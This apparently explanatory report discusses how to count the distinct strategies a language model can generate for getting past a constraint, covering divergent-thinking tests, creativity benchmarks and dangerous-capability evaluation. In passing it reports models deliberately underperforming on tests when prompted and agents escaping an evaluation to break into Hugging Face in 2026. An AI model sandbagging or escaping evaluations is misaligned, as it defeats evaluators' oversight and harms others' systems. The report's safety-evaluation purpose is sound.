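# Measuring how many distinct strategies a model can generate for escaping constraints

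## What is being counted, and why count it?

Divergent thinking means producing many different answers to a question that has no single right one. Psychologists measure it by asking people an open question, such as what they could do with a brick, and counting the different answers. Researchers now give similar tests to language models, the AI systems that write text. They can use such a test to count how many distinct ways a model finds around a rule or barrier. This number may matter for AI safety, because many of the measures that keep AI systems and their users from doing harm are barriers of some sort.

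A puzzle from early research on problem solving illustrates what is being counted. In *Reasoning in Humans*, Maier (1931) hung two cords from the ceiling of a large room, one near a wall and the other in the middle, and asked people one at a time to tie the ends together. Participants could use anything in the room, including poles, clamps, pliers, extension cords, tables and chairs. The goal is to join the cords, and the constraint is that nobody can hold one and reach the other. A constraint here means a rule, barrier or limit that blocks the obvious way to a goal.

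Maier had four solutions in mind. A person can anchor one cord partway across the gap with something heavy, such as a chair, and fetch the other. They can also lengthen a cord, or hold one and pull in the other with a pole. The hard solution is to tie a weight to the middle cord, swing it like a pendulum and catch it while holding the other. Each solution reflects a different idea of the difficulty. Someone who reaches for the pole thinks their arm is too short, while someone who makes a pendulum thinks the cord should move towards them. Whenever a participant found a solution, Maier said "Now do it a different way", and if the participant only modified the first solution, Maier replied that it was really no different.

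Maier's reply contains the counting rule. A strategy is a way of reaching a goal, identified by the mechanism it relies on, whatever its wording. Breadth is the number of valid, distinct strategies that a model produces for one task under a stated procedure. Suppose a model reads a description of the room and gives six suggestions: anchor the cord to a chair, anchor it to a table, add an extension cord, hook it with a pole, tie the pliers to it and swing it, or draw it in by magnetic force. Some of Maier's participants did mention a magnetic force, but nothing in the room supplies one, so that suggestion is not valid. Anchoring the cord to the chair and anchoring it to the table count as one strategy because they use the same mechanism, as would anchoring it to any of twenty pieces of furniture. The breadth is therefore four.

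Maier did not score people this way, but his records make it possible. Of 61 participants, 24 found the pendulum unaided, 23 found it after hints and 14 never did. Maier recorded which solutions the 23 who needed hints had found beforehand. Nine had all three of the easier solutions, thirteen had two, and one had only the anchor. The number of solutions each person had found is a breadth score. The definition mentions a procedure because the procedure can affect this score. Maier ended the session as soon as a person found the pendulum, so anyone who thought of it early had no chance to show what else they could find.

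### Terms

A test of a language model begins with a prompt, the text that the model receives. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists what else defines the test, including the model's version, its settings, the tools it can use and the limit on how much it can write. A sample is one output in reply to a prompt. Models usually pick each next word partly at random, so a second sample from the same prompt can contain a different list. An experimenter can ask once for a long list or draw a hundred samples of one idea each, and the two procedures may give different breadths.

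Somebody then has to decide which entries are the same strategy. A common shortcut is embedding distance, a number for how far apart two texts are in meaning. A program turns each text into a long row of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For two vectors a and b, the usual measure of closeness is the cosine similarity

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

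which equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. One minus this figure can serve as the distance. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) applies the measure to test scenarios, admitting a new one only if its similarity to every scenario already in the bank is below 0.78.

The shortcut is fast, but how close two answers are in meaning doesn't always show whether they use the same mechanism. "Use the pliers to grab the cord" and "use the pliers to swing the cord" differ by one word. The first treats the pliers as tongs, which is how stuck participants tended to see them when Maier handed them a pair as a hint. The second is the pendulum solution. In mathematics, *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) found that conventional diversity measures do not reliably detect differences in approach.

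Researchers test whether breadth is related to something else, such as success in a game, by computing a correlation coefficient, written r. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. The square of r is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variation.

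A test can measure a model's capabilities or its propensities. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and propensities as its behavioural tendencies. Both can affect test results. For example, a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate may do badly at a persuasion task (*Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, 2026). A prompt that asks for as many strategies as possible is meant to test capability. The number of distinct strategies a model generates in response does not measure its propensity to look for a way around a constraint unprompted.

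In practice, a model's propensities can affect the count. A model that tends to decline a certain kind of request will return a short list, however many strategies it could have produced. A model may also underperform on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes models doing so when prompted to, though a search of more than 2,700 test transcripts found no model reasoning openly about doing it unprompted. A low count is therefore weaker evidence than a high one. Testing with harmless puzzles removes most of a model's reason to refuse.

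A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, defines a skill as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". For these tests, the UK AI Security Institute uses question sets, long written tasks, simulated environments where a model has to act, and trials that measure how much a model helps human users.

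### From a list to an action

A model can list ways around a constraint, judge which would work, choose one, and carry it out. These are separate tasks, and breadth measures only the first. The definition counts only "valid" strategies, but the scorer decides which ones would work, and the model may not know.

An escape-room game shows how proposing strategies, choosing one and succeeding with it can be separate steps. *Beyond One Path* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of text games for agents. An agent is a model inside a scaffold, which is software that feeds the model information from its surroundings and turns its output into actions. In one game the agent has to deal with a beehive, and the direct approaches fail. The paper introduces a method that steps in after repeated failures. It first prompts the model to list only what the objects at hand make possible, and withholds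 both the goal and the record of failed attempts. In the paper's illustration, the model proposes making smoke with a newspaper and a lighter, and also washing the hive off with a hose. The method then restores the goal and the record. The model rejects the hose, because disturbing the hive makes the bees more furious, and chooses smoke. The game determines whether the action succeeds only after the model has chosen it.

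Judging and choosing happen together in that design, but they are different abilities. A model could correctly rate three plans as workable and then pick the slowest, or it could choose well from a poor list.

The widest gap is usually the one before execution, which means carrying out a plan in an environment where it can fail. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe how a model that answers a question about a situation differs from an agent that is in the situation. The model gets a few sentences with the relevant facts picked out, whereas the agent has to find those facts in a stream of messages and files. The model's answer is just text, while the agent's output triggers actions whose results change what it does next. They are writing about questionnaires on values and behaviour, and they call their evidence preliminary, but the same differences apply between listing plans and carrying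 one out.

In laboratory studies, models helped people write better plans but did not detectably help them do the physical work. In a study by the UK AI Security Institute, people without expertise who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). CSIS compares this with a trial in which 153 participants did the physical work. Models from mid-2025 did not significantly affect whether participants completed a multistage task. A trial of that size could miss a modest benefit, and the models are now well over a year old.

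Agents face fewer physical obstacles in software, and agents have already carried out an escape there. In July 2026, OpenAI agents left an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit evaluator, examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### Why count, and why not

The argument for counting is that whoever sets up a barrier has to anticipate every strategy that gets past it, while whoever wants to get past needs only one. For example, the designer of an escape-room game may want players to find a key and leave by the front door, but players don't need the key if a window opens. If the designer hears only that one test player got out in nine minutes, they learn little about what to fix beyond what that player did. A list of distinct ways out is much more useful. Defenders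 of real safeguards are in a similar position, since the UK AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

Success rates also fail to distinguish between models that solve nearly every problem but differ in how many strategies they can find. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave four models 80 competition problems in mathematics. When asked for one solution per problem, every model solved between 95% and 100% of them. When asked for several different solutions, the models produced 184, 152, 151 and 110 distinct valid strategies, or about 2.3 to 1.4 per problem. If someone blocked the favourite strategy on each problem, a model that had found more strategies would have more alternatives left.

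Current dangerous-capability evaluations do not routinely count the distinct strategies a model can generate. The overview in *FUSE* (2026) covers tests of hazardous knowledge, expert-level question sets, and autonomous agent tasks, which score what a model knows or whether it succeeds. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. For example, a test that stops after one failed attempt cannot rule one out, because the model might succeed with a different strategy.

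However, a model can list strategies in seconds, and most of them may fail in practice. Scorers can remove the plainly impossible ones, but for problems more complicated than tying two hanging cords together, they are often guessing whether a strategy would work. The count is also easy to inflate, because further samples can add strategies but never remove any. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) instead measures semantic entropy, which reflects how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings, and separately assesses whether the answers fulfil the task.

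The asymmetry can also be used to argue against counting strategies. If an attacker needs only one strategy, a model with one that works is more dangerous than a model with thirty that do not. Attackers may also be limited by something other than a shortage of ideas. CSIS describes the distance to a harmful outcome as a ladder whose rungs include money, materials, access and expertise as well as plans, and extra plans do not help a person who lacks the materials.

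Much of the disagreement goes away once we distinguish the list of strategies from the number of strategies on it. A defender can work through the list one strategy at a time, even if its length predicts nothing. Treating the length as a warning sign is a stronger claim. It holds only if models that generate more distinct strategies also succeed more often at carrying them out, and if the count predicts this better than an ordinary test of general capability does. How much several mediocre strategies raise the chance that at least one works depends on how many there are, how likely each is to work, and whether they fail for the same reasons.

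### Existing benchmarks

As of December 2026, no established benchmark gives a model a goal and a constraint and counts the distinct strategies it can list. Several similar benchmarks exist, but each lacks at least one of these elements.

*RoboWits* (2026), a set of problems for robots, includes constraints. One of its procedures takes a task, removes or alters the objects the current solution depends on, and adds others that make a different solution possible. This produces a family of tasks that each call for a new solution, whereas a breadth test would ask for many solutions to one task. *CreativityBench* (2026) likewise tests whether models can repurpose tools to reach goals in constrained settings. *DivAlgo* (2026) measures variety by checking how far a model's programs cover the algorithms in two different human solutions to the same problem, but programming exercises do not normally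 forbid the obvious algorithm.

The study by Yang and colleagues comes nearest in method, because it has models list strategies and separates those strategies by the decisive move in the argument instead of by wording. However, its problems contain no barrier to get around. Its 217 human reference strategies come from an online community in which many people post solutions, while each model answered each prompt once in the main experiment. The models therefore fell short of a crowd, and a single strong contestant might well list fewer strategies than the best model did. The crowd's list was also incomplete, since the models found 50 valid strategies that were missing from it.

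The games of Park and colleagues are the closest in subject. Each stage of a game has one goal, blocks the intuitive approach and allows four solutions that work by different mechanisms, for a total of 56 solutions across ten scenarios. The agent gets four attempts and can't reuse a solution that has worked, much as Maier asked for a different way. But the benchmark counts only foreseen solutions that the agent completes. An agent that thought of all four but carried out the steps incorrectly would score zero on this measure, and a fifth solution that the designers had not foreseen would not count. Inventive attempts that fail can earn a separate score, but it measures their quality, not the number of strategies.

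## How do psychologists measure divergent thinking, and do their tests work on models?

Psychologists have scored people's lists of ideas for decades, and researchers who study models have borrowed their tests. The most common test is J. P. Guilford's Alternate Uses Task. A tester names an everyday object, such as a brick, and the participant lists as many uses for it as they can, usually within a few minutes.

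Ellis Paul Torrance built a larger set of tests on Guilford's work and first gave them to schoolchildren in Minnesota in 1958. He replaced the brick with tin cans and books, which children handle more often. Other tasks ask a child to make a toy more fun, work out what would follow from an improbable event, or finish an incomplete drawing. One task comes close to a test of breadth. The child has to suggest how to solve the problem of Old Mother Hubbard, the nursery rhyme character who goes to fetch her dog a bone and finds the cupboard empty. She has a goal, but the obvious way to reach it is blocked. The Alternate Uses Task has no such barrier, so almost any sensible use is acceptable.

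### Scoring one set of answers

Both tests can produce four scores. Fluency is the number of valid ideas a person gives, and flexibility is the number of categories those ideas fall into. Originality is how rare an idea is among all the answers collected, or how unusual raters judge it. Elaboration is how much detail an idea contains.

Suppose 100 people list uses for a brick, and one of them gives the five answers below. The frequencies in the table are made up. The originality scores follow the rule in *Give your ideas a hand*, a study of gestures and creative thinking. An answer earns one point if only 5% of the group gave it, and two if only 1% did. For elaboration, an answer earns one point for each detail beyond the bare use.

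| Answer | Category | People who gave it | Originality | Elaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a wall | Building | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Build a small barbecue in the garden | Building | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Hold a door open | Weight | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold down papers | Weight | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Grind it up and mix it with egg to make paint | Raw material | 1 | 2 | 2 |

This person scores 5 for fluency, 3 for flexibility, 3 for originality and 4 for elaboration.

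Flexibility is the closest of the four to breadth. The wall and the barbecue count once because both use the brick for building, much as tying Maier's cord to a chair and tying it to a table counted as one strategy. Scorers have to agree on the categories, and they usually agree fairly well. In *Characterizing Creative Thinking and Creative Achievements*, two coders sorted uses for a brick, a newspaper and a shoe. Their agreement ranged from 0.76 to 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Some researchers instead count how often a person switches from one category to another, which would give the person who suggested the wall and the barbecue a score of 2.

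Psychologists agree much less about how to score originality. *Automated Graphic Divergent Thinking Assessment* lists several rules in use, including one that gives a point for each answer nobody else gave. Under that rule, the person with the brick scores 1, for the paint answer. If each answer given by fewer than 20% of the group earns a point, the barbecue answer also counts and the score is 2.

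The score also depends on who else took the test. In a group of twenty, an answer that only one person gives comes from 5% of the group, so nobody can earn the two points for an answer given by 1% of the group. Which answers are common changes over time too. Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021), in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*, give the example of using a paper clip to change the card in a smartphone, which was a rare answer a decade earlier but had become one of the most common.

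### The fluency problem

People who give more answers also tend to score higher on originality, partly because each extra answer is another chance to give a rare one. Suppose one answer in twenty is rare, no matter who gives it. Someone who lists ten uses will average half a rare answer, and someone who lists forty will average two. The second person's originality score is four times as high, though their ideas are no better. According to *The Dynamics of Creative Ideation*, correlations between fluency and originality often exceed 0.80. Olson and colleagues found lower correlations, 0.59 and 0.63, in their two full samples.

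*Gender Differences in the Distribution of Creativity Scores* found that flexibility and elaboration scores, like originality scores, overlapped with fluency because of how researchers compute them. Breadth scores also overlap with fluency. *Scoring Originality in Mathematical Problem-Solving* gave students unlimited time and concluded that their fluency probably reflected motivation, persistence and interest as well as divergent thinking.

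People and models can produce lists of very different lengths. In *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026) analysed uses for a shoe and a fork from 81 psychology students and 81 separate chats with ChatGPT-4o. The students gave 15.6 ideas on average and the model gave 43.8. If the same share of ideas were rare in both groups, the model's total originality score would be 2.8 times as high. The students had three minutes per object and answered aloud, so the fluency comparison is partly between speaking and generating text.

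Psychologists have several remedies. One is to average. *Entropic Movement Complexity Reflects Subjective Creativity Rankings of Visualized Hand Motion Trajectories* describes a score called mean originality: find the share of people who gave each answer, subtract it from one, and average the results over the person's answers. For the five uses of a brick, this gives

(0.20 + 0.95 + 0.60 + 0.70 + 0.99) / 5 = 0.69.

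With averaging, though, adding a common idea can lower the score. If the person adds "build a house", which 70 people gave, the score drops to 0.62, even though the earlier ideas are as good as before.

Another remedy is to have judges rate the quality of each idea and then average the ratings. The judges in the study of shoes and forks rated each idea from 1 to 5 based on how uncommon, how remote from ordinary thinking and how clever it was. Researchers can also score only the ideas that participants pick as their best, so that giving many ordinary answers doesn't affect the score. Or they can require the same number of answers from everyone.

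Averaging would remove the breadth that the score is meant to measure, so fixing the number of answers works better. If every model has to give thirty answers, a researcher can compare how many distinct strategies each list contains without rewarding a model for writing a longer list.

Automatic raters can favour a model's ideas over people's. Domanti and colleagues split the students into a more creative and a less creative half. Two trained human raters, who did not know where the ideas came from, gave the more creative students an average of 2.11, ChatGPT-4o 1.99 and the less creative students 1.96. When ChatGPT-4o rated the same ideas, it scored its own highest, at 3.49, against 3.07 for the more creative students. Two systems trained specifically to score originality also favoured the model's ideas. The preference disappeared when the researchers reduced each answer to its core idea,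 so the automatic raters seem to have rewarded detail. Such raters could score a detailed six-step plan as more original than a one-step plan that relies on the same mechanism.

### Naming unrelated words

Olson and colleagues designed a test that fixes the number of answers and needs no raters. In their Divergent Association Task, participants name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, in all their meanings and uses. Proper nouns and technical terms do not count. A program then averages the embedding distances between the nouns. For n nouns w₁ to wₙ, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the score is

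DAT = 100 × [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ (1 − sim(wᵢ, wⱼ)),

where sim is the cosine similarity and the sum runs over every pair. Ten nouns would make 45 pairs. In practice the program uses only the first seven valid nouns, which make 21 pairs, so that a few spelling mistakes do not spoil the result.

One participant named arm, eyes, feet, hand, head, leg and body. The 21 distances between pairs of these words, each multiplied by 100, range from 36 to 63 and add up to 1,056, which gives an average of 50 as the score. Another participant named hippo, jumper, machinery, prickle, tickets, tomato and violin. Those distances range from 85 to 114, and the score is 95. Most people score between 65 and 90, and the average is a little under 80. The highest possible score is 200, but almost nobody scores above 100.

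The test takes about a minute and a half, and people who took it twice, two weeks apart, got similar scores (r = 0.73). In the two full samples, scores correlated at 0.34 and 0.35 with flexibility on the Alternate Uses Task and at 0.32 with originality in both. Among 57 people who had followed the instructions most closely, both correlations were about 0.5. A separate group also tried four short problems that called for insight, analysis or finding a linking word. Those who solved more of them scored slightly higher on the word task (r = 0.16).

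Naming unrelated words differs greatly from finding uses for a brick, and even more from finding ways to join two cords. The words a participant names don't have to solve a problem. In the university's announcement, which Medical Xpress published as *People who are more creative can think of ideas with greater 'distances'* (2021), Jay Olson said the test measures "only a sliver of one type of creativity".

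### What the scores predict in people

Psychologists use these tests because they hope the scores predict creative work outside the laboratory. A test's predictive validity is how well its scores do this. Psychologists usually check it by asking people about their achievements in art, science, writing and other fields, and correlating the answers with their test scores.

Scores on divergent thinking tests correlate only weakly with creative achievement. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.22 from Kyung Hee Kim's 2008 meta-analysis and 0.17 from a later update, *Divergent Thinking and Creative Achievement* (Said-Metwaly, Taylor and colleagues). It also cites another review that found correlations near zero. The first two correlations account for about 5% and 3% of the variation in achievement.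 No short test could predict achievement closely, because people report their own achievements imprecisely and because luck and opportunity also affect what they achieve. Still, a high score is weak evidence of what a particular person will go on to do.

The evidence for the Divergent Association Task is less direct, because much of it consists of correlations with the Alternate Uses Task. If the Divergent Association Task relates to achievement only through what it shares with the Alternate Uses Task, its correlation with achievement is the product of the other two correlations. For example, if the two tests correlate at 0.5 and the Alternate Uses Task correlates with achievement at 0.2, the Divergent Association Task would correlate with achievement at 0.1.

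Divergent thinking also overlaps with intelligence. In *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking*, Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues (2021) combined 849 correlations from 112 studies, with more than 34,000 participants, and found an average correlation of 0.25. It rose to 0.31–0.37 when participants worked under test conditions, were told to be creative, and were scored on originality. In *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?*, Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues (2021) found that intelligence correlates with creative achievement at about 0.16. So divergent thinking tests predict creative achievement about as well as intelligence tests do, or slightly better.

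### Random nouns and a repair

Researchers have used these tests to ask whether models are more creative than people. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) lists eight such comparisons, and their results conflict. In one, 42 psychology students gave more original uses than ChatGPT-3. In another, GPT-4 beat 151 online participants. In a third, six chatbots did as well as 100 people overall, though 9% of the people did better than the chatbots. The studies used different samples, procedures and models. More fundamentally, comparing scores means little unless the test measures the same thing in people and in models.

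Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, tested this for the Divergent Association Task. They gave it to fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, ranging from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared the scores with two baselines they considered uncreative. For one baseline, a program drew nouns at random from WordNet, a large dictionary database. For the other, they told the same models to name ten words that would maximise their score.

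No group of models beat the random nouns at any setting. Most groups scored higher when told to maximise the score than when given the normal instructions. The researchers used a newer embedding program than Olson and colleagues did, because the original tends to exaggerate the distances between rare words.

Random nouns score well because two nouns picked at random from a dictionary are usually unrelated. People find it hard to pick words at random. After thinking of "cat" they tend to think of "dog", and the test is supposed to measure their ability to suppress or get past such associations. A computer can score just as well without that ability, as Schapiro and colleagues showed with a simple greedy algorithm. The algorithm starts with a random noun and repeatedly adds the noun that is, on average, least similar to those already chosen. Over 120 runs it averaged 94.1, compared with 81.1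 for 55 models and 78.4 for people. The human average comes from the original embedding program alone, while the other two figures average over three programs, so the scales differ slightly.

Despite these results, the test can still be useful for comparing models with one another, just as a spelling test shows which children spell well even though a dictionary contains every answer. It is also debatable whether the instruction to maximise the score is an uncreative baseline, since the model still has to come up with the words. But the results do show that a high score does not establish that a model is good at divergent thinking, because the model may have memorised a list of unrelated words or may use a procedure like the greedy algorithm.

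Nakajima and colleagues repaired the test by adding a requirement that random words fail. In their Conditional Divergent Association Task, a model receives a cue word and names ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible but still relate to the cue. For the cue "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a list that included fragmentation, harmony, coalition and inclusion. The researchers used 539 cues and computed two figures for each list. Novelty is the average distance between the nouns, exactly as in the original test. Appropriateness is the average closeness of the nouns to the cue,

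100 × (1 + sim(cue, noun)),

which runs from 0 to 200. A model's novelty counts only if its appropriateness is clearly higher than that of random nouns, by a strict statistical test.

Every model passed at every setting. Smaller models tended to score higher on novelty, while larger ones stayed closer to the cue, and no group did best on both. The researchers suggest that training models to follow instructions and behave safely makes their answers more predictable, but say they cannot establish the cause from their data.

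The repair resembles the rule that only valid strategies count towards breadth, but the appropriateness test checks only a model's average over hundreds of cues. A model could pass it with many irrelevant nouns among the relevant ones, and each irrelevant noun would raise its novelty score. In a breadth test, the scorer has to check each strategy separately.

### Which tests predict anything in models

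Schapiro and colleagues ran the same kind of check with models that psychologists had run with people. They gave four tests to 55 models from ten companies and compared the scores with the models' results on seven benchmarks of creative work. All 55 models had been instruction-tuned, which means they were trained further to follow requests rather than just continue text.

Two of the tests were the Divergent Association Task and its conditional version. In the third, the Parallel Association Chain Evaluation (PACE), a model starts from a word such as "rock" and produces chains of twenty words, each following from the one before. The score measures how far each word is from all the earlier words in its chain. The fourth, the Remote Associates Test, measures what psychologists call convergent thinking, which means finding a single right answer instead of producing many. For example, the word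 that goes with "cream", "skate" and "water" is "ice".

Three of the seven benchmarks measure creative writing. In Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two responses to a writing prompt. In EQ-Bench, another model compares pieces written for 32 demanding prompts. In the Mazur benchmark, models grade short stories that must include certain characters, objects and ideas. Two benchmarks, Hivemind and NoveltyBench, measure output diversity, which is how much a model's answers differ when it gets the same prompt repeatedly. In Kombine, models connect and blend unrelated things into new concepts, and in LiveIdeaBench, they come up with a research idea based on one keyword.

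The researchers calculated two figures for each pair of test and benchmark. What they call validity is the ordinary correlation, r. A high correlation may only mean that generally capable models do well at everything. The votes in Chatbot Arena, for instance, correlate at 0.87 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam that covers many subjects. The second figure, specificity, is what a test predicts beyond what general capability already predicts. To find it, the researchers took three steps:

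1. They fitted a straight line that predicts each model's benchmark score from its MMLU-Pro score.
2. They subtracted the prediction from the actual benchmark score. The remainder shows how much better or worse the model did than its general capability would suggest.
3. They correlated the creativity test with this remainder.

The result depends on three correlations. If v is the correlation between test and benchmark, a the correlation between test and exam, and R the correlation between benchmark and exam, then

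specificity = (v − aR) / √(1 − R²).

The same formula gives a rough estimate for people, with intelligence in place of the exam. If divergent thinking correlates at 0.22 with achievement and 0.25 with intelligence, and intelligence correlates at 0.16 with achievement, the specificity is (0.22 − 0.04) / 0.987, or about 0.18. If the correlation between divergent thinking and achievement is 0.17 instead, the specificity is about 0.13. These correlations come from different sets of studies, but they suggest that most of the small link between divergent thinking and achievement does not come from intelligence.

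Schapiro and colleagues also proved a limit on specificity. The three correlations constrain each other. If a test tracks a benchmark perfectly, for example, it must also track general capability exactly as closely as the benchmark does. From this constraint they derived

|specificity| ≤ v√(1 − R²) + |R|√(1 − v²).

If a test predicts Chatbot Arena perfectly, v is 1 and its specificity can be at most √(1 − 0.87²), or about 0.49. The limit matters little at the validities the tests actually reached. The Remote Associates Test had a validity of 0.62 on Chatbot Arena, so its specificity could have been as high as 0.99.

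Its actual specificity was 0.15. The table lists validity and then specificity for four of the benchmarks. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result, meaning that chance alone would produce one so large less than 5% of the time.

| Test | Chatbot Arena (writing) | Kombine (combining ideas) | Hivemind (output diversity) | NoveltyBench (output diversity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergent Association Task | 0.49\* / 0.39\* | 0.69\* / 0.32 | 0.30 / −0.01 | 0.06 / 0.08 |
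| Conditional version | 0.00 / 0.01 | −0.06 / −0.26 | 0.25 / 0.31 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| PACE | 0.71\* / 0.41\* | 0.70\* / 0.22 | −0.05 / 0.07 | 0.10 / 0.17 |
| Remote Associates Test | 0.62\* / 0.15 | 0.58\* / 0.14 | −0.24 / −0.12 | −0.02 / −0.01 |

The Remote Associates Test behaved like a test of general capability. It correlated with all three writing benchmarks, but its specificity was not significant on any of them. The Divergent Association Task did best on writing, with significant validity and specificity on all three benchmarks, including a specificity of 0.68 on the Mazur stories. It therefore has some value for ranking models, at least as writers, even though random nouns can score well on it.

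The conditional version, which fixes the obvious flaw, did not significantly predict any of the seven benchmarks. When Schapiro and colleagues tested its two components separately, novelty predicted none of them, while appropriateness correlated at 0.50 with Chatbot Arena and kept a specificity of 0.33. Models that stayed closer to the cue tended to do better in users' votes, but models that chose more distant words did not.

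No test significantly predicted output diversity, which is the most relevant result for breadth. One of the two diversity benchmarks, NoveltyBench, comes close to counting distinct strategies because it gives little credit for an answer that does the same job as an earlier one. Models' scores on it were almost unrelated to their ability to name ten very different nouns in one answer. However, the two benchmarks covered only 25 and 27 of the models, and with so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to count as significant. A modest relationship is therefore still possible, especially for the conditional version. That version's correlation with NoveltyBench reached 0.41 at one of three temperatures (settings that control how random a model's word choices are), but one such result among many comparisons is weak evidence.

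The models' answers to the word task help explain the finding. GPT-5.4 had the highest average score of the 55 models, and it used the noun "quasar" in 39 of 40 answers. Its 40 answers had room for 400 words, but it used only 98 different ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ranked fifth, included "justice" in every answer. Cohere's Command R+ ranked fourteenth but used 351 different words. The test measures the distances between words within one answer, so a model could repeat a single good list every time and keep its high score.

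Instruction tuning may be part of the reason. When the researchers compared five models before and after it, the average score on the word task rose from 77.4 to 81.4, while the number of different words over 40 answers fell from 296 to 97. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model went from 341 different words to 13 and named "basket" in every answer, yet its score went up. Schapiro and colleagues call this pattern jagged creativity, in which a model can be good at combining distant ideas in one answer but poor at varying its answers.

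Their method uses MMLU-Pro as its only measure of general capability. If a test and a benchmark both depend on some general ability that MMLU-Pro misses, the shared part will look like specificity. The results for creative writing could therefore be somewhat too high.

### What carries over to models

The four scores are calculated from a list of ideas in the same way whether a person or a model wrote it. Of the six suggestions for joining Maier's cords, five are valid, so fluency is 5. If each mechanism is a category, flexibility is 4, the same as the breadth. Elaboration should not affect the count of distinct strategies, since a page of instructions for swinging the pliers still describes only the pendulum solution.

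To score originality, researchers must decide whom to compare the model with. Well over 5% of Maier's participants found the pendulum solution unaided, so it would earn nothing under a 5% rule. It might be rarer or even more common among answers from a group of models. Training data may also include published answers to well-known tasks. Schapiro and colleagues mention that this has already happened with the Alternate Uses Task, and Maier's puzzle has been in print since 1931.

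Human norms for these tests do not predict how a model will score. A score of 78 on the Divergent Association Task is average for a person because of how people search their memories, and the figure of 15.6 uses for a shoe and a fork reflects how fast students can think and talk in six minutes.

The evidence that these tests are valid for people does not carry over to models either. The correlation of 0.2 between divergent thinking and achievement was found in people, and in models it may be stronger, weaker or absent. Researchers have to measure it again in models, as Schapiro and colleagues did for writing, output diversity and idea generation. None of their seven benchmarks requires a model to find a way past a barrier.

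## Do people who think of more ways to break rules break them more often?

People who think of more ways to break rules break them only slightly more often, judging by their own reports. Psychologists have studied the question with tests of malevolent creativity, the use of original ideas to harm others on purpose. People taking these tests list ways to get revenge in an everyday dispute. As in the Old Mother Hubbard problem, the person has a goal and faces an obstacle.

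### Listing ways to take revenge

Perchtold-Stefan, Fink and colleagues (2020), in *Creative, Antagonistic, and Angry?*, gave one of these tests to 105 people in Austria, most of them students. In one dispute, a neighbour offers to pay you to help renovate a flat, then insists after the work is done that you imagined the arrangement. The other disputes involve a classmate who spills coffee on an expensive book, a roommate who throws a party during exams, and a romantic rival. Participants had three minutes per dispute to write down as many original ways as they could to get back at the wrongdoer without anyone tracing it to them. The researchers told them that the situations were hypothetical and that they could list things they would never do.

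Four raters decided which ideas were at least slightly harmful, then rated those from 1 to 4 for harmfulness and for originality. Refusing to help the wrongdoer in future counts as slightly harmful, and framing them for a crime as highly harmful. The fluency score is the number of different harmful ideas. The total score counts only those with an average originality rating of at least 2. In the researchers' example, someone gives six ideas for dealing with the neighbour. Four are harmful, and three of those are original enough, so the person scores 4 for fluency and 3 in total. Over all four disputes, participants averaged 16.4 harmful ideas and a total score of 5.4.

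The total score differs from breadth in two ways. Ideas count separately unless they are identical, so spreading a rumour in the stairwell and spreading it online would earn two points, although the mechanism is the same. The raters also do not judge whether an idea would work or whether the wrongdoer could trace it.

Participants also took ordinary tests of idea fluency, such as listing uses for an object, and completed the Malevolent Creativity Behavior Scale, a questionnaire about how often they lie, play tricks on people or take revenge. The total revenge score correlated at 0.36 with ordinary fluency and at 0.34 with the questionnaire, so each accounts for about an eighth of its variation. The number of harmful ideas, which is closer to a measure of breadth, correlated at only 0.25 with the questionnaire.

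Ordinary fluency was almost unrelated to self-reported behaviour (r = 0.06). People who were good at listing uses for things did not report noticeably more lying or revenge. To see how much the revenge test adds, we can use the specificity formula from the previous section with ordinary fluency in place of general capability. The result is 0.32, barely below the original correlation of 0.34, so ordinary fluency explains almost none of the link between the revenge test and the questionnaire.

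Hostility is a more likely explanation. Revenge scores correlated at 0.42 with antagonism, a personality trait that includes manipulativeness and deceitfulness, and at 0.30 with how angry people felt when they arrived. Fluency, antagonism and anger each explained a separate part of the revenge score. Two people can therefore get the same score, one because they come up with ideas easily and the other because they are more inclined to hurt people.

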